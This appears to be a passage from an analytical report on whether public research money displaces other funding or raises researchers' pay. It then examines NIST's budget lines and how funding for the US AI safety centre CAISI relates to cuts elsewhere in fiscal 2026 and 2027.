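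Money for one field can also help others. Azoulay, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investment and Private Sector Patenting*, found that about half of the patents resulting from extra NIH money were for diseases other than the one it was meant for. If that holds generally, a field that loses money to another still benefits somewhat from that money, and an estimate based on budgets alone will overstate the harm.

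### AI and quantum in a shrinking agency

The NIH cases mostly come from years when the total was growing or flat in cash. The administration's request for fiscal 2027 would instead cut NSF's budget by 55 per cent, from $8.75 billion in fiscal 2026 to about $3.96 billion. Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that NSF would focus the remaining money on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science, and close its directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences.

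Neither chamber's committee has accepted a cut that deep. The House bill would give NSF $7.0 billion, a 20 per cent cut, and the Senate bill about $8.83 billion, slightly more than in fiscal 2026. In its report, the House committee tells NSF to prioritise research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing, but names no sum, according to the *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, which lobbies for social science. The House committee also encourages NSF to support research on AI's effects on society, but takes no position on closing the directorate where much of that work would belong. The Senate committee rejects the closure. It also says the administration ignored earlier limits on how much NSF could cut each directorate, which supports the suspicion that June's cut to biology broke the rules.

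COSSA's table shows the House bill cutting NSF's research account by 10.3 per cent, but this understates the cut because the House would also move science education into that account. Education had a separate $938 million in fiscal 2026. With education counted in both years, the cut is 20.6 per cent.

The other fields' loss under the request has two sources, the smaller total budget and the protection of AI and quantum. Suppose, for illustration, that the protected fields have $700 million and keep all of it. The other fields would fall from $8,050 million to $3,263 million, a loss of $4,787 million. If NSF instead cut every field by the same percentage, the others would keep $3,646 million. Protection therefore accounts for $383 million, or 8 per cent, of their loss, and the smaller total accounts for the other 92 per cent. The 8 per cent equals the protected fields' original share of the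 budget, and it would be the same for a cut of any depth. The protected fields' share of NSF's budget would rise from 8 to 18 per cent, even though their funding would not increase.

The $383 million figure is based on the assumption that the administration would have requested the same total without its interest in AI and quantum. It might have requested less, since those fields may be a large part of why it wants to keep NSF at all. In that case, protecting them might not have taken any money from other fields. Budget tables can't settle this because they show only the request the administration made. The Senate bill is some evidence that support for NSF's total in Congress doesn't depend on the protected fields, since the committee would keep the overall budget about level while also rescuing the social sciences.

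## Does public research money displace other funders or only raise researchers' pay?

Public research money can reduce spending by states, companies and charities (crowding out) or increase it (crowding in). For example, a company may pay for a project because a public grant has already paid for the laboratory. Economists mostly measure these responses in dollars, so their estimates don't show whether the extra dollars buy more research or pay the same researchers more.

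### Universities and state governments

Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman (2016), in *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding*, measured how other funders respond to federal money at US universities. They used an annual survey in which universities report how much each academic field spent from each type of funder. Their data cover 3,460 fields, roughly equivalent to departments, at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. They kept only fields that had federal money every year, which account for about 91 per cent of the federal research money in the survey.

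A 1 per cent rise in federal money came with 0.47 per cent more from industry, 0.41 per cent more from nonprofit organisations and 0.22 per cent more from state and local governments. These increases are small in dollars because federal money pays for 63 per cent of university research, while each of the other three sources pays for 5 or 6 per cent. An extra federal dollar therefore came with 9 or 10 cents from all three together, including about 2 cents from state and local governments.

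Converting percentages to dollars matters most for computer science. In the top quarter of mathematics and computer science departments, 1 per cent more federal money came with 1.2 per cent more from industry and 1.1 per cent more from nonprofits. Lanahan and colleagues describe this as better than a one-to-one return, but the return in dollars is much smaller. Federal money and the universities' own funds make up about 90 per cent of research spending in those subjects. If the leading departments have a similar mix, an extra federal dollar came with no more than about 16 cents from industry and nonprofits. Across mathematics and computer science as a whole, they found no reliable response.

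A department with a rising reputation tends to win more money from all funders, which could produce these results even if federal money attracted no other funding. To address this, Lanahan and colleagues analyzed changes from year to year, which removes lasting differences between departments, and used earlier years' funding as instruments for the current year's. But if a department's reputation is still rising, it affects both past federal grants and present industry contracts, and the instruments don't solve the problem. The model also failed a standard test of its instruments, though that test is unreliable with as many instruments as this model has (61). Lanahan and colleagues don't claim to have shown cause and effect. The state result is the least reliable because it also failed a second test that the industry and nonprofit results passed.

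The estimates may also depend heavily on departments that gained or lost a funder entirely. State and local governments gave nothing in 40 per cent of the observations, and Lanahan and colleagues replaced each zero with $1 to take logarithms. On that scale, a department's first $50,000 from its state counts as a change nearly 16 times as large as a doubling of its existing funding.

Studies of whole states have instead found that federal research money displaces some state funding. Wu (2009), in *NSF's Experimental Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR)*, followed all 50 states from 1979 to 2006. EPSCoR gives money to states that win few federal research grants. When states received this money, they cut their own support for academic research, so about a third of the federal money in effect replaced state funding. Wu and Merriman (2017) found a smaller effect for public universities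 between 1985 and 2012. Each extra federal dollar came with 15 cents less from the state, and the cuts were larger when federal funding was growing slowly.

*Strategic investment of public funds* covers 2006 to 2021 and separates universities from the states' own agencies, such as transport and environment departments. Federal grants to universities had no clear effect on state funding for them, but each federal dollar granted to state agencies came with 35 cents more state money. The proposed reason is that a state keeps most of the benefit from research on its own roads and rivers, while the benefits of a medical discovery spread everywhere.

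Both findings have caveats. The regressions are in percentages, so 0.35 per cent corresponds to 35 cents only if the two governments spend about the same amount. About 17 per cent of what states recorded as their spending on academic research in 2021 was federal money they were passing on, which could hide a cut in their own contribution.

These results don't necessarily contradict each other. If a state has a fixed research budget and favours departments that have just won federal grants, those departments will show crowding in even though the state spends no more in total. Comparing states can reveal that total spending hasn't risen, which comparing departments can't. The state-level studies are therefore the better guide to whether federal research money displaces state money at universities, and their estimates range from no effect to a loss of about a third.

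If the loss were large, we would also expect states to step in when federal money falls. *States pioneer a new frontier in US science funding* (2026) reports that the federal share of US basic and applied research fell from nearly 48 per cent in 2009 to just over 34 per cent in 2023, and that some states are now spending more. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports that the states' own research spending, excluding what legislatures give directly to universities, rose from $3.3 billion in fiscal 2024 to $3.5 billion in fiscal 2025, while federal support for it fell by 3.1 per cent. That implies a federal cut of a little over $20 million and an increase of roughly $200 million from the states themselves, so most of the increase must have had causes other than the federal cut.

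### Companies

Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, set out the evidence that the Congressional Budget Office uses. In a much-cited review of research from before 2000, David, Hall and Toole called the evidence "ambivalent" on whether public research replaces private research or encourages it. Most later studies have found that public research encourages private research. The budget office now assumes that an extra federal dollar for non-defence research raises other research spending by 25 cents over ten years. By contrast, it assumes that an extra federal dollar for roads and other infrastructure leads state and local governments to cut their own spending by 15 cents.

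The 25-cent figure relies mainly on Fieldhouse and Mertens's *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), which examined the historical record of every significant postwar change in research appropriations at five federal agencies. Campbell and colleagues used its data to add up the later responses of companies and of state and local governments. The NBER paper *Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R and D* reports a higher figure, 33 cents of other money per federal dollar at 272 universities, compared with 8 cents in previous studies. Lanahan and colleagues cite 26 cents from the paper's later published version.

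*Debunking the Myth That Federal R&D Investment “Crowds Out” Private R&D*, from ITIF, a think tank that argues for more federal research, gives a range of 10 to 30 cents for money spent in universities and government laboratories. It also quotes an OECD finding that a dollar given to firms results in $1.70 of research. That total appears to include the government's dollar, so firms would be adding 70 cents.

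Grants to individual firms are harder to judge because officials choose firms that look promising. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand* (Romer, 2001) describes two studies of the same US grant programme for small businesses. Josh Lerner found that recipients grew faster than similar firms, which may show only that officials chose well. Scott Wallsten found that recipients used the grants in place of other money and did little or no additional research.

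Defence budgets offer a way around this problem, because they rise and fall with wars and changes of government. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) used the fact that some industries, such as aerospace, always depend on defence money much more than others, such as textiles. They predicted each industry's public research funding by multiplying its country's total defence research budget by a fixed share for the industry, then used the prediction as an instrument for the funding the industry actually received. The prediction should have little to do with an industry's prospects, since the share is fixed and the national total changes for military reasons.

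Their data cover 26 industries in OECD countries over 23 years, along with French firms from 1980 to 2015. In the OECD data, a 10 per cent increase in government research money for an industry led its companies to spend about 5 per cent more of their own money on research the following year. For individual French firms, the increase was 1.2 per cent.

The same percentage effect implies very different amounts of money depending on how much companies spend relative to the government. At the average spending levels in the OECD data, where companies spent nearly 12 times as much as the government, a public dollar draws in $6 of private money. In US aerospace in 2002, where the two spent fairly similar amounts, it drew in about 64 cents. If companies spent 100 times as much as the government in some field, the same calculation would give $52 for every public dollar, which is not believable. Companies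 far outspend governments in AI, so an evaluator should not apply a percentage of this kind to it.

Aircraft makers may expand their research after a war starts because they expect more orders. Moretti and colleagues tested this by checking whether other military spending also predicted research, and found that neither weapons purchases nor military pay did once they excluded research from both. Companies may also relabel ordinary spending as research. This was common enough in the 1990s that US tax authorities rejected 20 to 30 per cent of the research spending claimed for a tax credit each year, according to Romer. Moretti and colleagues reply that relabelling wouldn't raise productivity, and productivity did rise. But their productivity test combines public and private research, so the government's own research could have produced the gain.

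The table shows how much other funders added, or cut, per extra public dollar.

| Public money | Who responded | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| EPSCoR grants, 1979–2006 | State governments | About −33 |
| Federal research money for public universities, 1985–2012 | State governments | −15 |
| Federal research grants to state agencies, 2006–21 | State governments | About 35 |
| Federal money for university departments, 2010–14 | States, industry and nonprofits | 9 to 10 |
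| Federal life sciences money at universities | All other funders | 26 to 33 |
| Federal non-defence research, over ten years | Companies and states | 25 |
| Research subsidies to French firms, 1980–2015 | The same firms | 85 |
| Government research money for companies, OECD | Companies in the same industry | 64 in US aerospace, 600 on average |

A safety institute mostly pays its own staff, so estimates based on subsidies to firms are a poor guide to its effects. Estimates for university and government research are closer, but many come from medicine, where a public discovery can lead a company to develop a drug. A safety test published by an institute gives a company less to sell than a medical discovery does. The test might lead the company to hire people to fix the problems it finds, or to drop a similar test of its own. Neither effect would be visible in the company's total research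 budget.

### Charities

Donors who care only that a cause gets enough money have a reason to give less once the government pays for it. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne found that charities also cut back their fundraising after winning government grants, and that this explained much of the fall in private donations. Donors who have never heard of a grant may therefore give less because the charity didn't ask them.

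*Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education* found milder displacement at one large public university, using every private donation it received from 1938 to 2012. National Science Foundation (NSF) grants increased the number of donations but reduced their average size. Research money from other federal agencies had neither effect. The NSF grants may act as advertising that attracts new donors who give less. These effects appeared for only one agency at one university, so they may not hold elsewhere.

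AI safety organisations that rely on a few large foundations differ from a charity with thousands of donors because a foundation's staff will usually know about a government grant, since the applicant has to disclose its other income. They can respond by cutting their contribution or by moving it to a group that governments won't fund. If the money goes to another AI safety group, the government's grant has not reduced foundation funding for AI safety as a whole, even though the first organisation has lost foundation income. An evaluator would need to know where the foundation's next grant went.

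### When the money goes into pay

Romer's argument begins with an identity. If people are the only input, spending on research, E, equals the number of researchers, N, multiplied by their average wage, w. For small changes, the percentage rise in E is the percentage rise in N plus the percentage rise in w. Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in pay brings ε per cent more people into the work. The share of new money that buys more researchers is then

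ε / (1 + ε)

and the rest goes into pay. If ε is 1, half the money buys more research. If ε is 4, 80 per cent does. If the number of trained people is fixed, ε is 0 and all the money goes into pay.

Romer stresses that raising researchers' pay is a different problem from displacing other funders. If a public dollar draws in 25 cents of private money, as the Congressional Budget Office assumes, the programme would look successful in a study of spending. But if the supply of researchers is fixed, the whole $1.25 could go into higher salaries. Each firm that wins a grant can still hire more people, and the programme looks effective because its records don't include the firms that lost those people.

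*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) tests this with US wage data. In the main example, as Romer reports it, a defence build-up between 1980 and 1984 raised federal research spending as a share of GDP by 11 per cent. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 per cent and aeronautical engineers' by 5 per cent. If federal money had paid for all physicists, an 11 per cent increase would have bought only about 4.5 per cent more of their time. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50 per cent too high.

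The pattern across occupations supports Goolsbee. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a column about the study, reports that pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. The column also claims that most of the money went into salaries, a stronger claim than the "significant fraction" in Goolsbee's own summary.

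Higher pay can displace research without anyone cutting a budget. A computer company with no federal contracts has to match the higher salaries to keep its engineers. If pay rises by 5 per cent and the company's research budget stays the same, it can afford nearly 5 per cent less of their time, and this crowding out would not appear in its accounts.

More encouragingly, Moretti and colleagues found in their simpler regressions that public money raised the number of research workers in an industry by much more than it raised their pay. In France, employment grew about as fast as research spending. Their estimates using the defence instrument were mostly too imprecise to confirm this. Moretti and colleagues suggest that researchers may have moved in from other industries or countries. This is consistent with Romer's view, since one industry can hire freely from others even if the total number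 of researchers is fixed.

Over a longer period the number of researchers can grow, most quickly through immigration. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of US doctorates in natural science and engineering going to foreign students doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 a year, while the number going to citizens rose by about a quarter, from 8,000 to 10,000. Training takes longer. In the results from Fieldhouse and Mertens that Campbell and colleagues use, the number of researchers peaks about five years after an increase in appropriations and then falls back. The number of new science and engineering doctorates barely changes until about the sixth year and peaks around the tenth. Campbell and colleagues also assume that all the extra doctoral graduates would have worked as researchers anyway, with less training.

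CAISI's $10 million is too small to affect the pay of machine-learning researchers in general. But few people have experience testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and their pay could rise if several governments and AI companies recruited them at once. Hiring researchers without that experience would bring the added cost of persuading them to change topic, which Myers estimated for medical scientists.

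### The Alignment Project

The clearest case of joint public and private funding in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which AISI opened to applicants in 2025. It pays for research on keeping AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* lists a budget of over £15 million and grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with larger ones possible. The public funders include AISI, its Canadian counterpart and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and the private funders include Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and SafeAI.

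ResearchConnect gives one total for all the funders, without showing how much of the money is private or whether it is new. Suppose the public bodies put in £10 million and the others £5 million. If the others would have spent their £5 million on something unrelated, the public money attracted an extra £5 million to alignment research. If they would have spent it on alignment research through their own grants, the project added at most £10 million. Whether the public share is new also needs checking. Money from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency could appear both in that agency's spending on AI safety and in the project's total, so an evaluator who added the two would count it twice.

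Philanthropic funders joined the project, which shows that a government programme doesn't necessarily drive them away. It is weaker evidence that they gave more than they otherwise would have. A foundation that stepped back because a government had arrived would have little reason to announce it, so its grant records would be more informative than its statements. For example, a foundation that joined the project and then closed its own call for alignment research would have moved its money without adding any, while one that kept its other grants level would probably have added to the total.

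The project should ease the shortage of researchers because it accepts applicants from anywhere in the world, including start-ups and independent teams, and looks for people in cryptography, complexity theory and cognitive science as well as AI. Any work these people give up is mostly outside AI safety, though some may only add a few words about AI to a project they already had in mind. Recipients can also get cloud computing credits. Romer noted that a government can get researchers more equipment far more cheaply by subsidising equipment alone, because most research spending goes on salaries. Computing credits work in the same way, and they should add to the research done as long as computing capacity isn't scarce.

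### Counting people instead of money

How much a government institute adds to the number of people working on safety depends more on its staff's previous jobs than on the general level of pay. Suppose an institute hires 20 researchers, 12 from safety teams at AI companies and charities and 8 from other fields. If the old employers refill half of the 12 posts with people new to safety and leave the rest empty, the number of people working on safety rises by 14. The institute's accounts would show 20 researchers, and a study of spending might find no displacement, since the old employers could have spent the saved salaries on safety in other ways.

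The same count also has to include where researchers go when they leave. A researcher who moves from an institute to a company's safety team still works on safety, and the institute has in effect paid for some of the company's training. One who leaves to build more capable models takes that training out of safety research. Neither move changes the institute's appropriation. An institute could answer much of this question by publishing its staff's previous and next employers, grouped by type of work so that nobody could be identified.

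## Where does the money for the US AI safety centre come from?

CAISI has no appropriation of its own. NIST funds it from a budget line for artificial intelligence, one of 11 lines that share the money for NIST's laboratory programmes. The others include quantum science, biotechnology, cybersecurity and measurement research. AI safety does not account for most of the cuts to other programmes. The AI line's increase could explain at most 8 per cent of what they lost in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposes to increase the AI line and cut the others, and the increase could explain between nothing and a sixth of those cuts.

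### The first two years

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, after fiscal 2024 had begun. In March 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, announced up to $10 million for it in the fiscal 2024 spending law. An earlier Senate draft had proposed a $68 million increase for NIST, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking AI Provisions in FY24 Appropriations Bills*. In a March 2026 presentation, Gates and Szakal put NIST's laboratory programmes at $857.2 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. Congress funded NIST in fiscal 2025 through a stopgap law that covered the whole year.

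The AI line received $51.0 million in fiscal 2025, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. But NIST obligated, or legally committed itself to pay, only $38.2 million for AI that year. That was 75 per cent of the year's amount, compared with 97 per cent for quantum science and 98 per cent for biotechnology. Unfilled jobs don't explain the difference, because the AI and quantum lines both had about 17 per cent fewer staff than authorised posts.

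NIST seems to have kept its leftover AI money for AI. It planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI in fiscal 2026, $14.0 million more than that year's appropriation. That excess is slightly more than the $12.8 million it had failed to commit the year before. None of the laboratory account's leftover money expired, so a spending floor for CAISI would not force NIST to rush out contracts every September.

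Because of the delay, the growth of AI spending depends heavily on how it is measured. Appropriations for AI grew by 10 per cent in fiscal 2026 and would grow by 30 per cent in 2027 under the administration's request. NIST's actual and planned obligations for AI would grow by 83 per cent in 2026 and 4 per cent in 2027. An evaluator could justifiably use either series, but combining the 83 per cent from one with the 30 per cent from the other would count the same money twice.

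### What the other laboratories lost in 2026

For fiscal 2026, Congress set a floor of $55 million for NIST's AI work and a ceiling of $10 million for CAISI within it. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*, by the budget blogger fedbudgetguy, says the president signed the law on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. NIST then allocated $56.0 million to AI work. The extra million is a small hint that NIST would have spent about this much without the floor, since an agency forced to spend more than it wanted would be expected to stop at $55 million. However, managers may also have wanted to be sure of meeting the floor.

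The table shows appropriations for the laboratory programmes in millions of dollars, leaving out local projects.

| Programme | 2025 | 2026 | Change | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 51.0 | 56.0 | +5.0 | 73.0 | +17.0 |
| Quantum science | 62.0 | 90.0 | +28.0 | 62.0 | −28.0 |
| Biotechnology | 41.1 | 57.4 | +16.3 | 38.0 | −19.4 |
| Communications and cybersecurity | 135.2 | 135.2 | 0 | 128.1 | −7.1 |
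| Core measurement science and services | 388.8 | 332.0 | −56.8 | 284.7 | −47.2 |
| Exploratory research | 26.4 | 25.4 | −1.0 | 20.0 | −5.4 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 44.9 | 43.4 | −1.5 | 35.9 | −7.5 |
| Disaster resilience and fire | 52.8 | 51.2 | −1.6 | 42.2 | −9.0 |
| Neutron research | 55.0 | 53.3 | −1.7 | 45.3 | −8.1 |
| All laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | −13.3 | 729.2 | −114.7 |

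The laboratories lost a net $13.3 million in 2026. AI, quantum science and biotechnology together gained $49.3 million, while five other programmes lost $62.6 million. Almost all of that loss fell on core measurement science and services, which shrank by nearly 15 per cent.

In March, Gates and Szakal described this as a $13.25 million reduction spread across the programmes that NIST was not protecting. Those programmes lost almost five times that amount, because their cuts also paid for growth in the protected ones.

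If Congress would have given the laboratories the same $843.9 million with or without an increase for AI, then $5.0 million (8 per cent) of the $62.6 million that the five programmes lost went to AI. Another $44.3 million went to quantum science and biotechnology, and the remaining $13.3 million reflects the laboratories' smaller total budget. On this assumption, quantum research accounts for much more of the cuts to the core measurement programme than AI safety does.

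Even the $5.0 million may not all have gone to CAISI. NIST gives CAISI's existing budget as $11 million, which leaves $45 million of the 2026 total for its other AI work. Whether that other work gained or lost money depends on CAISI's 2025 budget. If CAISI had $10 million in 2025, NIST's other AI work had $41 million and gained $4 million in 2026. If CAISI had $2 million, the other work had $49 million and lost $4 million to CAISI. The first case seems likelier, because 2025 was funded by a stopgap law, which mostly continues the previous year's spending, and Schumer had announced up to $10 million for CAISI in that previous year. In that case, most of the new money in 2026 went to NIST's older AI research, and CAISI's budget grew by only about $1 million.

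NIST's $11 million also exceeds the $10 million ceiling. The wording Federal Budget IQ quotes allows up to $10 million "to expand on" NIST's AI efforts through CAISI, so NIST could read the ceiling as applying only to the expansion. The extra $1 million may also be the same $1 million by which the AI line exceeded its floor.

### Did NIST only relabel existing work?

Funding for quantum science rose 45 per cent in a single year, while core measurement science lost about as much money as all three favoured fields gained together. NIST could produce that pattern without changing any research, by moving existing quantum measurement projects from the core measurement heading to the quantum one.

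The staffing figures are evidence that NIST did not relabel many of its own scientists. If it had moved teams into these budget lines, authorised posts should have risen, but they fell from 141 to 130 in quantum science and from 163 to 150 in biotechnology. Most of the growth was in money for outsiders. Across AI, quantum science and biotechnology, planned obligations for services bought outside the government rose from $8.6 million to $62.7 million, and grants rose from $11.6 million to $27.5 million. Pay rose by only about $4 million.

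NIST could still have moved existing grants and contracts between headings, which wouldn't be visible in the totals for each line. If it did, the table overstates both what quantum science gained and what core measurement science lost.

AI is the only favoured field where posts increased, from 81 to 93. Over the same year the laboratory programmes as a whole lost 225 posts, but most of these must have been vacant, because NIST expected the programmes' actual staff to grow slightly, from 2,218 full-time equivalents to 2,281. It expected AI staff to grow from 67 to 82. Some of those 15 additional staff may have transferred from other NIST laboratories, and the loss to those laboratories would not appear in any programme's budget.

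The 2027 figures are easier to check. NIST calculates its proposed increases and cuts from a "base", which is the 2026 amount plus an allowance for inflation. The allowance is 1.69 per cent for all 11 budget lines, so NIST didn't shift money between lines before calculating the changes. The cuts it lists are therefore real proposals to spend less on those lines.

### What the 2027 request adds and cuts

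The administration wants to raise NIST's AI budget by $16.1 million above its base, all of it for CAISI, whose budget would go from $11 million to $27 million. About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid testing of new AI systems from the US and abroad, and $5 million for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. In June, Gates and Szakal put CAISI's new budget at $28.0 million, apparently because they assigned it the whole $17.0 million rise in NIST's AI budget since 2026. About $0.9 million of that rise is the inflation allowance for all of NIST's AI work, so $27 million is the better figure.

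Salaries and benefits for 34 new posts would take about $5.1 million of the increase. The rest would go mainly on contracts, equipment, utilities and outside services. NIST also forecasts how many testing reports CAISI would publish without the money, a baseline that budget documents rarely include. It expects eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By 2029 it expects 12 with the increase and five without. An agency asking for money has a reason to understate what it would do without it, so the difference between the forecasts is probably an upper limit on what the increase would add.

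NIST might also be slow to spend the increase. At its 2025 rate, it would obligate about $55 million of a $73.0 million AI budget in the first year.

Nine other lines would lose a total of $145.1 million from their bases. The largest cuts would be $52.9 million from fundamental measurement research, $29.5 million from quantum science and $20.4 million from biotechnology. Only measurement services, the eleventh line, would keep its full base. NIST lists quantum science and biotechnology among the investments it would "protect", although the request would cut them by 32 and 35 per cent.

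NIST would abolish no posts in the nine budget lines. In quantum science, $12.3 million of the cut would come from grants and $4.6 million from research contracts. If CAISI's increase displaces quantum research, university groups and contractors would lose funding first, and the loss would not appear in NIST's staff numbers.

### Did AI cause those cuts?

The request would change the mix of NIST's research in favour of AI, but the administration might have made the cuts regardless.

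The assumption least favourable to CAISI is that the administration had already settled on $729.2 million for the laboratories. In that case, if AI had stayed at its base of $56.9 million, the other lines would have lost $129.0 million instead of $145.1 million. The AI increase would therefore account for $16.1 million, or 11 per cent, of their losses.

Even keeping AI at its base could be seen as generous when everything else is shrinking. If the administration had cut every line by the same 15 per cent, AI would have received $48.4 million. The request gives it $24.6 million more than that, which is 17 per cent of what the other lines would lose. I think 11 per cent is the fairer figure for an advocate who asked only for the increase, and 17 per cent for one who also fought to protect AI from the general cut.

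The AI increase could have taken close to nothing from other laboratory programmes. Excluding AI, the fiscal 2027 request would give the laboratories $656.2 million, exactly $150.0 million less than the same programmes received in 2025. The fiscal 2026 request for all laboratory programmes, including AI, was $707.2 million, also $150.0 million below their 2025 total. The simplest explanation is that officials repeated the previous year's proposed cut and then added $22.0 million, exactly the amount by which AI funding would rise between 2025 and 2027. If so, the other programmes would have faced the same cuts without CAISI.

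This reading assumes that the 2026 request left AI funding at about $51.0 million. If that request also raised AI funding, the match is a coincidence, and the cuts proposed for the other programmes that year were smaller. Either way, the administration already wanted much smaller laboratories a year before it made this request.

The 2027 request would also cut budgets that have nothing to do with CAISI. The Congressional Research Service reports that the request would cut the Commerce Department by 12.4 per cent and the science agencies in the same bill by 31.3 per cent. NIST's laboratories would lose 13.6 per cent, close to the figure for the whole department. The request would also end NIST's $175 million programme of advice centres for small manufacturers, which has a separate account from the laboratories.

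NIST's stated reasons don't show whether these cuts funded the AI safety centre. It justifies the quantum and biotechnology cuts in the same words, as a way to meet its legal duties cost-effectively and to free money for core measurement work that fits its priorities in emerging technologies. This looks more like standard wording than an account of where the money went. The priorities could refer to AI, but quantum science and biotechnology are emerging technologies too, and the largest cut falls on core measurement itself.

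Some evidence points the other way. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the White House's senior science adviser expected overall federal research funding to fall in 2027. An administration that puts $5 billion into AI while shrinking research as a whole is clearly willing to favour AI over other fields. That preference could have deepened cuts to other research that a single NIST account wouldn't show. But CAISI is a tiny part of the AI spending, most of which is for using AI in science rather than testing whether AI is safe.

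Officials' working papers would show better than any published table whether the CAISI increase displaced other research at NIST. If a draft of the request from before the increase had the other budget lines at their final levels, it would show that the increase displaced nothing inside NIST, whereas a draft with the same total as the final request but more for quantum science would show that it did displace other research.

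### The $1.85 billion that isn't for research

In April, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to House appropriators, citing NIST's $1.85 billion budget for fiscal 2026 and asking Congress to maintain and increase it. Twenty-five other organisations signed the letter. ARI had earlier welcomed the 2026 law's "major increase" for NIST.

Local projects account for $663.2 million of that total, or more than a third. The table shows NIST's budget with and without them, in millions of dollars.

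| Fiscal year | NIST total | Local projects | Total without them | Laboratory programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,460.0 | 303.0 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 |
| 2025 | 1,157.0 | 0 | 1,157.0 | 857.2 |
| 2026 | 1,847.1 | 663.2 | 1,183.9 | 843.9 |
| 2027 request | 853.9 | 0 | 853.9 | 729.2 |
| 2027 House committee | 1,299.8 | 274.6 | 1,025.2 | 725.4 |

NIST's headline budget rose by 60 per cent in 2026, but only by 2 per cent without local projects. Laboratory funding fell, so all of that 2 per cent increase went to maintaining and repairing NIST's own buildings. The $5.0 million increase for AI was less than 1 per cent of the headline rise.

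The projects include the University of Kansas Cancer Center and a health science complex at the University of Maine, according to Strategic Partnerships' *NIST Secures Boosted $1.85B Budget Request Under Appropriations Agreement*. Some have AI in their names. The laboratory account includes $1.03 million for an AI centre at the University of Maryland, which Citizens Against Government Waste's *University of Maryland* lists as a request by Representative Ivey. That money is outside NIST's AI line and has no obvious connection with testing advanced models, but a search of the budget for AI spending would include it.

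Local projects also inflate the Commerce Department's total. The Senate Appropriations Committee announced that the department would get $744 million more in 2026 than in 2025. Funding for NIST's local projects, which was zero in 2025, equals 89 per cent of that increase. AIP's budget tracker, *FY2027 National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2026), leaves local projects out of its figures because Congress has recently added so many. Any measure of what happened to AI research or the fields around it should also exclude them.

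Local projects might displace laboratory work on a far larger scale than CAISI could. The 2025 law contained none. The 2026 bill contained over $1.7 billion of them, according to Federal Budget IQ, but its total was level with the year before, so other spending in the bill had to fall. The House committee's plan for 2027 gives NIST $274.6 million for local projects and cuts its laboratories by $118.5 million, so less than half of the project money would have covered the entire cut.

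However, Congress would not necessarily give the laboratories the money saved by cancelling local projects. Funding for local projects at NIST fell from $303.0 million in 2024 to zero in 2025, while the laboratories received $857.2 million in both years. This is weak evidence because the 2025 stopgap mostly repeated the previous year's amounts, but it suggests that funding for a project may have little effect on funding for a laboratory programme in the same account. The same may be true of CAISI and quantum science.

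### Where things stood in early December 2026

The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill, H.R. 8845, by 32 votes to 28 in May, according to fedbudgetguy. It accepted nearly the same total for NIST's laboratories as the administration had requested, but rejected the administration's plan to end support for small manufacturers.

If the House committee matched the administration's request for AI, it would have to cut the other laboratory lines by $3.8 million more than the administration proposed. Even if the administration did add CAISI's money on top of the other laboratories' funding, a committee that holds the total fixed would take it from those laboratories, which is the two-level problem described earlier.

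The Senate Appropriations Committee released its version of the bill on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate amount for AI or CAISI, so it is not evidence that senators accepted the $27 million. The summary also doesn't separate out local projects, so NIST's own programmes, which received $1.18 billion in 2026, could receive less than the $1.1 billion.

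The Senate bill totals $81.06 billion, about $3.7 billion more than the House bill, but NIST won't necessarily get any of the extra money. Preparations for the 2030 census compete for it. The Senate bill has $1.9 billion for the Census Bureau, against $1.5 billion in the House bill, and that difference is about 25 times the increase requested for CAISI.

The stopgap law is due to expire on 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation reports that negotiations over the full-year amounts are continuing in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. If CAISI's funding continues at the 2026 rate, which is capped at $10 million a year, it could receive up to about $2 million for the 72 days the stopgap covers. NIST could also use any AI money left over from earlier years.

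If Congress passed another stopgap extending the 2026 rate for the whole year, the laboratories would receive about $844 million, some $115 million more than under the request and even further above the House bill. CAISI would stay at about $10 million and lose its chance of an extra $16 million. Campaigners for CAISI therefore have a reason to want a regular spending bill, while quantum and measurement researchers would do better if negotiations failed. Congress could avoid this conflict by adding an exception for CAISI to the stopgap.

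A separate bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), would put CAISI into law. The House Science Committee approved it by 29 votes to none in June. It would authorise $20 million a year, which is double the existing ceiling but $7 million less than the administration requested. If appropriators treat that amount as a limit, the bill could keep CAISI's funding below the request.

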